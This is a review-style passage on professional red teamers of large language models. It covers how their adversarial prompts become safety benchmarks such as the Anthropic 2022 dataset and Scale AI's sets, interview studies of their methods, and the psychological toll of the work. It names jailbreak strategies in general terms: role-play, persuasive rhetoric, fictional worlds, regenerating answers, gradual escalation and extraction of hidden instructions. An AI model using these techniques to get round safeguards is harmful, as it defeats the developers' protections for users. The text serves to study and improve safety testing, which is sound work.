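# Professional red teamers as a source of AI safety evaluation data, and how their work is studied

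## What professional red teamers do and how their prompts become test data

Red teaming an AI model is structured testing in which people or programs try to make the model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour. It often happens before release and with the developer's cooperation, so that the developer can fix faults before an attacker finds them. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester types a request that the model should refuse, reads the answer, and rewords the request until the model complies or the tester runs out of ideas. Some people now do this for a living. Developers and researchers collect many of the prompts these professionals write into test sets, then run them on later models to measure how safe those models are.

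The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the original practice, because AI red teams mostly look for flaws in single models, whereas the older exercise questioned whole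 plans, including whether anyone should build the system at all. This criticism applies especially to test sets, since a list of prompts can only test how a model responds to text.

An *adversarial prompt* is an input written to make a model fail a safety requirement. A *seed prompt* is an existing prompt that a person or program uses to make new variants. In *automated red teaming*, a program, usually another language model, writes the prompts. The *target model* is the model under test. A *judge*, either a person or a model, decides whether a response counts as a failure, and an attack succeeds if it does. The *attack success rate* is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether an "attempt" was one prompt, one conversation or one person's whole session.

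NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* splits the field into security red teaming, which tests whether an attacker can steal data from a system or disrupt it, and content red teaming, which tests whether the model's output breaks the rules set for it. The prompts in most safety test sets belong to content red teaming. Prompts that ask a model to write malware belong there too, although developers look for people with a security background to write them.

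### Who writes the prompts

Red teamers come from different groups, which studies often combine. Large developers employ their own. Microsoft (2025) says it formed its AI red team in 2018 and describes lessons from the team's testing of 100 generative AI products. According to Microsoft, the team's members speak 17 languages between them and use language models to attack other language models. The company calls expert red teamers a limited resource and has released software to help them get more done in the time they have. NVIDIA also has its own teams and postpones a release when a model does poorly in their tests.

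*O que faz um red teamer de IA?* (2026), a careers article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, cites a vacancy for a red team engineer at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paying US$320,000 to US$405,000 a year. The post called for experience in security testing and bypassing model safeguards, and the ability to automate tests. Exame warns that this pay is not an average. Other posts go to people who assess content or know one field of risk well, who need not be engineers.

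Developers also contract red teaming out to companies such as Scale AI, which employs its own red teamers. Ten of its full-time red teamers wrote the 1,000 prompts behind *Adversarial Robustness*, the company's public ranking of models. Candidates went through three rounds of interviews, with take-home quizzes and live sessions in which they had to get open-source models to give harmful answers. Scale AI chose people for their creativity and their different ways of approaching a model. Their backgrounds include chemistry, data analysis, rhetorical theory, special education and photography.

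Microsoft formalised its use of outsiders in July 2026, when Siva Kumar (2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Part of the programme funds research through unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no deliverables attached. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that the University of Washington received $25,000. The recipients are sponsored researchers rather than red teamers for hire. The rest of the programme is closer to contract work, as Microsoft is building a network of specialists who join its red teaming directly where its own staff lack a language, regional knowledge or a technical background.

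Unlike professionals, crowdworkers pick up short tasks on an online marketplace, and red teaming may be one task among many. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic's behalf, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. Other red teamers volunteer through contests. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes one, the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which recruited diverse communities to find weaknesses in image generators. Hobbyists attack models for fun, out of curiosity or for material to post on social media.

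"Professional" here means someone who does red teaming as paid work, on staff or under contract. Crowdworkers are also paid, but they aren't hired for their skill at this task, and piece-rate pay encourages them to focus on quantity. Ganguli and colleagues saw some of their workers repeatedly submit the same sentence, changing only the words in two blanks. The 17 workers they hired through the freelance platform Upwork, at $20 an hour or more, are borderline cases. The distinction affects whom a finding applies to. For example, the interviews behind NVIDIA's definition included academics, hobbyists and artists as well as security professionals, so a statement about "red teamers" based on them may not apply to professionals.

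### From a risk brief to a test item

A red teamer writing a prompt on computer crime might start from a brief that lists the risks to cover. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe the brief used at Scale AI, which crosses eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, with 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. In an invented example, a red teamer assigned the capability "exploitation" and the tactic of claiming a respectable job might draft a prompt in which a user who claims to test networks for a living asks for a program that breaks into a certain firm's systems.

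Drafts vary a lot in style and length. Scale AI's ten writers used slang, memes and indirect cultural references even in direct requests. Their prompts averaged 290 characters, though those with fictional scenes were much longer. The company found that prompts of 1,000 to 1,999 characters tended to work best.

Next the red teamer tries the draft on a target model. In the interface that Ganguli and colleagues built, a tester first wrote a short description of the planned attack and then held a conversation of about four turns. At each turn the tester saw two candidate answers and picked the more harmful one. Language models generate text partly at random, so two answers gave the tester two chances to catch a failure. Red teamers also revise their prompts during the conversation. One who expects a refusal may back off or open a new chat with a slightly different approach, as NVIDIA describes,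 and one who thinks the model is about to comply keeps trying small variations.

According to Exame, a red teamer's job includes recording the conditions under which a failure occurs. Engineers can do little to fix a failure that nobody can reproduce. Each record in the Anthropic data contains the full transcript, the model's type and size, the tester's description of the plan and rating of success, and an anonymous number for the tester.

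Someone then labels the severity of the model's response rather than the prompt, since the same prompt may get a refusal from one model and working code from another. Scale AI ranks responses as not harmful, low harm or high harm. Under its rules for hacking, usable instructions in answer to a general question count as low harm, while detailed instructions for a specific attack count as high harm. A program aimed at the firm in the invented prompt would therefore count as high harm.

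A second annotator checks the first annotator's label and the reasons for it. If the response may be harmful at all, a group of experienced red teamers and safety reviewers also examines it. For a possible "high harm" rating, three specialists judge the response independently and must reach consensus. The procedure is careful, but its one weakness is that the team that wrote the prompts also grades the answers.

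A member of the safety team who had written none of the prompts and had seen no model responses chose which ones went into the set, removing duplicates and clearly low-quality items. A test set then pairs each prompt with a rule for scoring answers to it. *FORTRESS*, a set of 1,010 expert-written prompts on national security and public safety by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, attaches four to seven yes-or-no questions to every prompt so that a program can judge the answers.

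A prompt written by a person may be reused years later as a seed for new prompts, as training material or as a baseline for an automated prompt generator. Among 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), ten reported that they reuse existing datasets and benchmarks, often to create new datasets for particular attacks. Others write prompts from scratch or derive them from people's interactions. *AutoRed* (2025) presents a program for generating adversarial prompts and uses several human-written collections as baselines, including the 313 mostly handwritten prompts in StrongREJECT and 700 items from BeaverTails.

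### Searching for failures and running a benchmark

A red teamer drafts and revises prompts to find failures that nobody knew about, and a single instance is enough to show that the model can fail that way. NVIDIA says explicitly that the purpose is not to measure security. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed list of prompts with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can repeat it and compare models. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends both, with evaluations to measure whether a system behaves as intended and red teaming to probe it with hostile or unexpected inputs.

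A poor score on a safety benchmark reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score does not establish that the model is secure, because the possible attacks are endless and developers can patch a model against published prompts or train on them. Known exploits can still help developers avoid repeating old mistakes, and NVIDIA's own tool garak stores them and replays them on other models for this purpose.

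Turning red teamers' prompts into a fixed benchmark always loses something, most obviously the red teamer's ability to back off or press harder after seeing the model's answer. Scale AI limited its 1,000 prompts to a single turn for simplicity, though its red teamers also know how to attack over many turns. Ganguli and colleagues may have found one consequence of using fixed prompts. Earlier work at Anthropic with a static set of prompts had found that a model behaved much better when given 14 sample conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant. Against live testers, the same measure made no discernible difference, and they suggest that the static prompts were less adversarial.

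A red teamer who revises prompts against one model keeps the wording that defeats it, so the resulting set may be unfair to that model when it is compared with others. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined this problem in ordinary tests of language understanding. Sets that people had built against one model were harder, but there were signs that they hurt that model's results disproportionately. The paper recommends evaluating many models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model it was built to defeat.

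Scale AI tried to avoid the problem by having its red teamers write 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting a particular model, which meant they got no feedback while drafting. The set still isn't neutral, because the team had trained mostly on three models (Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus). Scale AI concedes that this could make those models look worse, because the red teamers knew their weak points, or better, because the developers might have trained them on the team's earlier attacks.

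Test sets also become less useful over time. The models in Scale AI's ranking date from about 2024, and even then the best of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave only 8 high-harm responses to 1,000 prompts, with a margin of 8 either way. The margins of the top six models overlap, so the set could barely distinguish them. Published prompts can also leak into training data. The safety filters tested in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did much worse on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 published ones, which is consistent with overfitting to public sets and perhaps leakage. Knight and colleagues made only 500 of their 1,010 prompts public. Withholding prompts slows leakage but prevents outsiders from checking them.

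### The Anthropic dataset of 2022

The collection that Ganguli and colleagues released is the early model for large human-written attack datasets, and it already has most of the difficulties described above. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the 324 crowdworkers, all in the United States, made 38,961 attacks. They were asked to make an AI assistant behave badly, and could use a short list of suggested topics or choose their own. They were warned about the content and could avoid any subject. The assistant ran on models of three sizes and four types. One type was a plain language model, and another had sample conversations as its only safeguard. A third generated 16 answers and showed the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to raise its harmlessness scores. Software assigned workers to models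 at random, and workers did not know which one they faced.

Workers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4, and by this measure about 35% succeeded. Separately, a *preference model*, which Anthropic had trained on the workers' choices between pairs of answers, scored each of the assistant's replies for harmlessness, and the analysis used the score of the worst reply in each conversation. Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger according to the preference model's scores, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

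People did not agree well with each other either. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated success on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 for the reviewers and the original attacker together. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker as well raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues call this level of agreement poor to fair. Any success rate from the dataset therefore depends a good deal on the raters' personal opinions about what "bad" means.

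The collection is also less varied than one might expect from its size. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and many attacks are near-copies because workers submitted fill-in-the-blank prompts. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had trained on some. Anthropic's researchers found in informal tests of the same models that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked, but the released data contains no attacks of that type. Some workers asked for instructions on weapons or drugs, and it was unclear whether they knew enough to judge the answers. These gaps are the paper's best argument for using people with training and specialist knowledge, though it contains no controlled comparison between such people and the workers.

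Anthropic published the data on GitHub in August 2022, after using a pattern-matching filter to remove conversations that seemed to contain personal details such as addresses and identity numbers. It shared the data partly because they were expensive to collect, despite the risk that others could use them to train a deliberately harmful model. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing brought the total to at least ten times that. Anthropic itself used the data mainly for training. Nearly half the attacks (17,739) targeted the largest model prompted with sample conversations, because the preference model was trained on choices between that model's answers. In the accompanying datasheet, Anthropic proposed that outsiders use the data to study red-teaming software and the effect of safety measures, but cautioned that the data do not cover all harms. It also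 said that it would not update the collection. Researchers who use these conversations as a test today have to consider that the target model may have been trained on them.

### Scale's cyber-misuse set

Scoring has become much more elaborate. For example, in November 2026, Oathout and colleagues reported on 1,849 single-message, human-written prompts about computer crime, which Scale AI had run on six models that September. A language model judged the responses, marking a violation when a response served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

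An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had the highest rate, producing violations on 44% of the prompts, or roughly 810 of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or fewer than 19 prompts. The 44% figure is for one model and is not an average for open-weight systems.

Defenders in this field need the same knowledge as attackers, so the topic of a request is a poor guide to its harm. Scale AI's scoring framework for its red teaming therefore grades the request and the response separately. Graders first judge what the user was after from the prompt alone, because a prompt looks more malicious next to a dangerous answer and less so next to a harmless one. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. The two grades together determine the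 severity, from P2 (medium) to P0 (critical). For example, the same working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. A cover story does not lower the grade, so the invented penetration tester in the earlier example is graded on the actual request. The framework also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which a violation rate alone would miss, since a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

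Scale AI sells this kind of testing to AI laboratories, companies and public bodies, so the article also advertises its services. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, but the company wrote the prompts, set the rules, ran the test and benefits from the conclusion that models need more testing. The article also recommends a harder test than the one behind its headline numbers, which used 1,849 single messages and a language model as judge. It urges developers to test models as coding agents that write and run programs, since attackers use them that way. It also urges them to score whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and to have security experts judge what the agent built.

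## What interviews with red teamers show about how they write prompts

A published test set contains only finished prompts, not the failed drafts or the writer's reasons for changing them, and companies rarely let outsiders watch their red teams at work. Researchers who want to know how people write adversarial prompts have therefore often interviewed the writers. Four such studies covered quite different groups, and professionals were a minority in most of them.

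### Who the researchers interviewed

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. They began with the people who posted most about attacking chatbots and asked each one to suggest others. The participants' job titles included penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), distinguished engineer, game designer and artist. One participant handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time. Derczynski works at NVIDIA, and the company's definition of red teaming draws on these interviews.

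The researchers used *grounded theory*, a method of building an explanation from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis. They attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts, sorted the labels into 16 categories and worked out how the categories were related. They stopped after interviewing 28 people because further interviews were adding little.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 practitioners. The interviewers searched for published datasets on Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where researchers share datasets and code, and found 107 suitable people. They ranked them by downloads, citations and GitHub stars, and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, 12 had made their own red-teaming datasets and 10 had reused other people's. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted.

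For *Organization Matters*, a study of workplaces, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, and then through the participants' own contacts. The paper gives the number of participants as 17, but several of its totals add up to 15. The researchers used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and they describe the other 15 people as taking part in the "formal study". The average age they report, 26, also matches those 15. A figure such as "11 of 15" therefore leaves out the first two people.

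*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events: the DEF CON exercise of August 2023, an expert test of election misinformation in January 2024 and a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, a month later. The research institute Data & Society ran the project jointly with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that had helped to host the DEF CON exercise. The team wanted to know how people should organise red teaming and what part the public should play in it, so it also interviewed auditors, policy experts and officials. The report covers the conditions under which people write prompts more than how they write them.

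| Study | People | Backgrounds | Red teaming was their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 28 | Engineers, academics, students, artists and others, mostly active in their own time | "Some"; no exact number |
| *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* | 22 | 15 PhD students, 1 undergraduate, 1 high-school student, 5 others | None listed as such |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 | 10 at technology companies, 5 university researchers, 2 on government projects | 7 |
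| Singh and colleagues | 26 | 9 in industry, 4 with government roles, 4 academics, 5 event participants (3 of them college students), 3 contracted red teamers, 1 at a non-profit | 3 |

About 15 of the 93 interviewees had red teaming as their job, if Inie and colleagues followed their own definition of "some" (four to six people) when they wrote that some participants worked on company red teams. This may be an undercount, because Ren and colleagues also interviewed three engineers and a product manager who did red teaming alongside other duties, and Singh and colleagues describe people's roles only broadly to protect their identities.

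In these studies, the evidence about drafting prompts comes mostly from enthusiasts, and the evidence about building datasets comes mostly from doctoral students in computer science. Inie and colleagues note that formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time of their interviews, and that strategies may differ in formal settings. Ren and colleagues offer the best evidence about professionals, but all the participants worked in one country and more than half had under a year's experience.

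### Where the ideas come from

Participants in the 2022–23 interviews got many of their ideas from each other. Someone would post a screenshot of a successful attack in a group chat, and others would try it, change it and post their own versions there. One participant compared this to improvised theatre and estimated that at most a dozen people were active on Twitter. Professionals did the same, and those from different employers shared an invitation-only Slack workspace. One professional told Inie and colleagues that his team had attacked its first system with a method from academic research, then started again on the next ones and built up a set of tools as Twitter users were doing.

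Having a goal also helped one participant, who said the hard part was knowing what he wanted from the model and that he was "full of ideas" once someone gave him a goal. Another, who tested for bias, worked from a grid. He listed 10 to 20 ways of approaching a model on one axis and attributes such as gender, age and ethnicity on the other, then wrote prompts for the combinations. Scale AI's brief for cyber prompts has the same structure, crossing attacker capabilities with tactics. Such a brief limits what red teamers write about, but these accounts suggest it can also give them ideas.

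From the interviews, Inie and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 12 strategies and 35 techniques, one of which appears under two strategies. They sorted the strategies into five families:

- changing the language, format or tone of the request
- persuading the model with the kind of rhetoric that works on people
- describing a world in which different rules apply
- using fiction, a familiar genre or a role
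- exploiting how models work, for example by generating an answer again

Participants supplied most of the technique names, while the researchers devised the strategies and families. The catalogue lists what people were trying that winter, but not how often they used each technique or how well it worked, because the researchers chose not to count. Many of the techniques had stopped working on popular models by the time the paper appeared. Someone designing a test set could use the catalogue to look for kinds of attack the set is missing, but not to decide how many prompts of each kind to include.

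People who red team in an organisation also get ideas from hostile users, hints from developers, conversations with clients and checklists from managers, according to Ren and colleagues. One company recruited particularly aggressive users to work alongside its professional red teamers. Closeness to developers has a drawback, however. A university researcher in the study thought that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for faults in that process and become less creative. Another participant's manager told the team to use its imagination and avoid published strategies, on the assumption that engineers had already fixed the weaknesses those strategies exploit. Ren and colleagues object that this discourages red teamers from testing known weaknesses thoroughly.

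Some participants also got help from language models. One professional needed large amounts of false information to test a system, but convincing examples were scarce, so he collected some from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several ways. His team adopted the method. He was unusual, as 11 of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on the available tools, which they complained were inaccurate or did not fit their needs.

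A research scientist interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* used a language model to cover many risk categories and had people supply prompts that he considered more nuanced and sophisticated. Interviews can show that practitioners believe in this division of labour, but not whether they are right about the quality of the prompts.

### Revising an attempt and deciding to stop

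Few of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed planned a whole attack before starting. One described falling into a "trance state of trial and error" and losing an hour or two to a question he had not meant to pursue. The researchers compare this to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, in which a practitioner treats the case as unique, tries something, and uses the result to explore the problem and test a hunch about it.

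After a refusal, the easiest option is to repeat the request, because the model's answers vary. Participants also reworded requests with synonyms or changed the tone. One read each output for problems and worked backwards to the wording that might have caused them. Another described how the answer he got differed from the one he wanted, then asked the model what request would have produced the answer he wanted. In longer conversations, some began with a modest request and asked for a little more each time. One participant did this with a famous thought experiment about turning the world into paper clips, starting by asking how he could own more paper clips.

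Earlier text in a conversation can get in a red teamer's way, because the model builds on all of it. One participant said that once the model starts putting werewolves in a story, the only remedy is to undo the conversation until they are gone. Starting a new chat clears all the earlier text.

Because of these habits, a prompt that looks like one attempt in a dataset may be the twentieth version, or the same words may have failed many times before they worked. One participant complained about people who generate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and conclude that the model is "12% toxic". That figure is the rate for one prompt, and it is weak evidence of how often users would see such an answer. A dataset that keeps only one successful response would also leave out the other 99 tries.

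It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. If a tester tries to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions, the chatbot may invent some. A few participants solved this by running a model with hidden instructions they had written themselves, so they could compare its answer with the real text.

An attack has no natural end, because the tester can always try another wording. Inie and colleagues call red teaming a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for problems with no clear stopping rule and no complete list of solutions. People stopped when the output was "good enough", which depended on their goal. Hobbyists often wanted the model to obey them, while professionals were looking for ways it failed. Most non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. The researchers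 give no such estimate for professionals, so these times can't be used to measure professional throughput.

Participants found it difficult to explain how they chose what to try next. One credited his intuition, which let him make "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Others talked about spells and alchemy. One rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and instead described a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. Inie and colleagues regard this knowledge as a real skill learned through experience. That is plausible, but nobody measured whether participants with stronger intuitions succeeded more often, so we can't tell from the interviews whether it is skill or confident guesswork.

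The red teamers interviewed shared what they knew through screenshots, blog posts and chat groups. Most had no organised record of their prompts or the outputs, and many thought they should have one. One described his notes as a "jumbled mess". Newcomers could therefore study other people's successes far more easily than their failures. By contrast, the software used to collect Anthropic's 2022 dataset saved both successful and unsuccessful conversations.

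### How harm categories and success criteria shape a dataset

The 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* disagreed about what kind of task red teaming is. Twenty saw it as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about attack success rate, coverage and diversity. The other two saw it as classification, which means first defining harmful content and then measuring how accurately a system detects it. The researchers link the first view to training in reinforcement learning. But only four participants gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their background, so such training can't explain why most of the twenty held that view.

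Two participants gave the harmless example of a user asking a chatbot for the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. Whether this request gets into a dataset depends on whether the list of harms includes copyright. Someone who reuses an existing dataset usually adopts its list of harms. One practitioner, however, removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation.

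Others made similar judgments about what mattered. One devoted most of his dataset to illegal activity because he considered it more serious than false news about celebrities. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, gathered candidates from people and published papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. One participant selected prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool and kept only those whose responses a second model classified as unsafe, so the makers of both tools helped determine what counted as harm.

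Practitioners who collect real conversations can choose their categories before or after seeing the data. One practitioner fixed 22 categories in advance, which made the test systematic but could have left no place for an unexpected harm. Another grouped the conversations afterwards into six types of risk. This allows for surprises, though it depends more on the researcher's judgment.

The definition of success matters as much. Suppose the chatbot declines to give the lyrics, then quotes the chorus anyway. Practitioners found such mixed answers difficult to classify. Or suppose it invents a Sheeran song. This counts as a success under a loose rule, because the model went along with the request, but not under a strict one, because the user got nothing real. Participants faced the same question when a model answered a dangerous request with fictional instructions. The choice of rule changes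 the success rate. It also changes the dataset if the writer keeps only prompts that succeed, since a loose rule will retain prompts that produce useless answers.

According to the researchers, these practices tend to overlook context, type of interaction and the specific user. A dataset of single messages with no stated user or setting will miss all three, as the lyrics request illustrates. A website licensed to publish lyrics may properly answer the request when a general chatbot may not. A user could also ask for one line at a time, and no single message would look like a request for the whole song. And if a young child asks for a song with explicit lyrics, copyright is no longer the main concern.

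Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only with single messages. The interviewers often found no answer to the question "risk for whom", because participants had a general population in mind and did not separately consider groups such as teenagers or older adults. None of the participants had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

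Practitioners reused familiar datasets so they could compare a new method fairly with earlier ones, and they used single messages because these are easier to score in large numbers. One participant had run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. The researchers come from human-computer interaction, a field that puts great weight on the circumstances of use. They did not test whether a dataset built their way finds more serious failures. They cite an experiment in which certain models became 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English, which supports their point about interaction, but they support their points about context and users more by argument than by experiment.

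### What organisations ask for and what they leave untested

Professional red teamers often have little say in what they test for. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed worked at a social media company whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. He and three coworkers divided up a list of keywords and checked whether the system used any of them. Their meetings covered only the assigned words. An outside expert working on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such tests can miss misleading or cruel answers that contain none of the listed words.

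The timing of the work also limits what it can change. Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding can require an expensive redesign. One contracted red teamer described a test of weather prediction software in which his team found a way into the underlying system and paused its sensors. Managers had at first liked the team's invented weather disasters and considered using them for promotion on social media, but they later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. He said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Another red teamer said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the team should deliberately lose to the *blue team*, the colleagues defending the system.

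Red teamers had little power to resist pressure. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Several participants also described psychological strain from having to read or watch harmful material. These pressures can affect the data, since a red teamer who expects trouble over a finding has a reason to stop early or choose an easier target. Ren and colleagues heard about these conflicts only from the red teamers, not from their managers.

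Red teamers usually reported their findings to the blue team or the department responsible for the product, and often had to propose fixes as well. University researchers told Ren and colleagues that they reported to regulators, whereas companies tried to avoid regulators' attention. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry. Singh and colleagues note that companies have traditionally kept the results of internal red teaming private, and that public events let people test systems already built but not shape those still in development. They argue that red teaming should examine how an organisation builds a model and how society will use it, as well as how the model responds to prompts.

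Users were largely absent from the process, and few participants used research on them. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was meant to protect, the answers included people who believe others easily, teenagers, and "only consumers" of one company's platform. Exceptions included a product manager in children's education who wanted to test for misleading content that his company called "not good" rather than harmful. A team working on an AI system for psychological therapy had consulted psychologists, but their advice had not revealed what the team later found, that users grew impatient with the standard questionnaires when a machine administered them.

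Researchers outside companies have more freedom to choose what they study but less secure access to the models. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reported that OpenAI had banned his lab from its API because the team's work, which required producing and evaluating harmful content, broke the terms of use.

### Comparing the accounts with the prompts

Interviewees do not remember every revision, and they may describe their work as more orderly, skilful or principled than it was. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to tell them about illegal activity. One participant talked about subjugating AI systems, then asked them not to attribute the remark to him. To get more than general descriptions, the researchers asked people to share their screens and attack a model during the interview while explaining what they were doing. This reveals steps that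 people might forget to mention, although they may choose an attack that is easy to demonstrate because a researcher is watching.

To protect participants' confidentiality, Inie and colleagues do not match job titles to individuals, so readers mostly can't tell whether a remark about intuition or record-keeping came from a company red teamer or a hobbyist. Ren and colleagues do list each participant's role, so readers can see, for example, that the warning about closeness to developers came from a university researcher.

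The interviewers for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* took the most direct precaution against participants remembering their work as better than it was. They read each participant's papers and any public description of the dataset beforehand, then asked about the decisions behind them. Participants would find it harder to exaggerate a dataset's variety to someone who has studied it. But a published dataset leaves out failed drafts, and the accompanying paper may also make the process look neater than it was. The method also depends on people who publish, which favours academics over company red teamers whose prompts remain private.

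None of the four teams describes systematically checking what people said against the prompts they had written. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the methods people know and the reasons they give, but weak evidence of how often they use each method or how well it works. A researcher could do such a check with Anthropic's 2022 dataset by comparing each tester's stated plan with the conversation that followed.

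## What the work does to the people who do it

Some of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed found the material they handled distressing. Content moderators, who review what people post online and remove what breaks a platform's rules, have long had the same complaint. Unlike moderators, red teamers have to make the model produce the material they review.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a red teamer can take on the persona of an adversary, such as a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan that this person might use, and then judge the model's output. The persona can also be harmless, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice. Some red teamers first have to study a hateful group to learn how its members behave. Red teamers usually see a refusal when an attempt fails and the harmful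 text or image they were trying to get when it succeeds, so people who are good at the job see more harmful material. How upsetting this is depends on the assignment. Testing whether a chatbot reproduces song lyrics, for example, is unlikely to be distressing.

### The AURA study

The main evidence on paid red teamers comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of what it terms "responsible AI content work", meaning jobs that involve moderating content, labelling data or red teaming. Between June and August 2023, the researchers surveyed 67 people employed in such work and interviewed 22. Nine survey respondents did red teaming, only four of them exclusively, as did seven interviewees, one of them exclusively. The researchers recruited people who were still doing the work, and they acknowledge that the sample may leave out those who quit because of it.

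Red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with content, and a median of 1.5 hours a day without a break. In the whole sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week with content, and the median unbroken stretch was 3.5 hours a day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that red teamers had lower exposure because the role was not yet an established full-time profession. Companies such as Scale AI have since employed full-time red teamers, so the 2023 figures may understate their exposure.

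Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good", and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Those exposed for more hours a week tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did those exposed for longer without a break (0.43). These correlations cover all 67 respondents, most of whom were moderators, because the nine red teamers were too few to analyse separately. They also don't show that the work caused the worse sleep.

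One finding was specific to red teaming. The better people were at getting a model to misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves for having done it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a form of *moral injury*, the distress of acting against one's own moral beliefs. The finding is based on workers' own accounts. The researchers did not measure whether skill was related to self-regard, and they don't say how many people felt this way. They later held workshops with 14 content workers, who were less likely to say that moral injury accurately described their work than they were for most of the other problems on the list. However, only one participant identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer.

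Two interviewees ran prepared lists of prompts and evaluated the model's answers. One of them found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." A prepared list can reduce the discomfort of writing a vile request, but the red teamer still has to read the response. Another drawback, for anyone building a dataset, is that a person who only runs existing prompts does not contribute new ones.

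All 67 survey respondents had access to professional support such as therapy. Forty-eight used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One red teamer did not feel affected enough to go, and another interviewee said the well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff supplied by an outside company. In China, red teamers told Ren and colleagues that their employers rarely acknowledged the psychological toll. One said managers had gradually replaced the men on the team testing for pornographic content with women, until the whole team was female. This is one person's account, but average exposure can hide who gets the worst assignments.

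### Evidence from other professions

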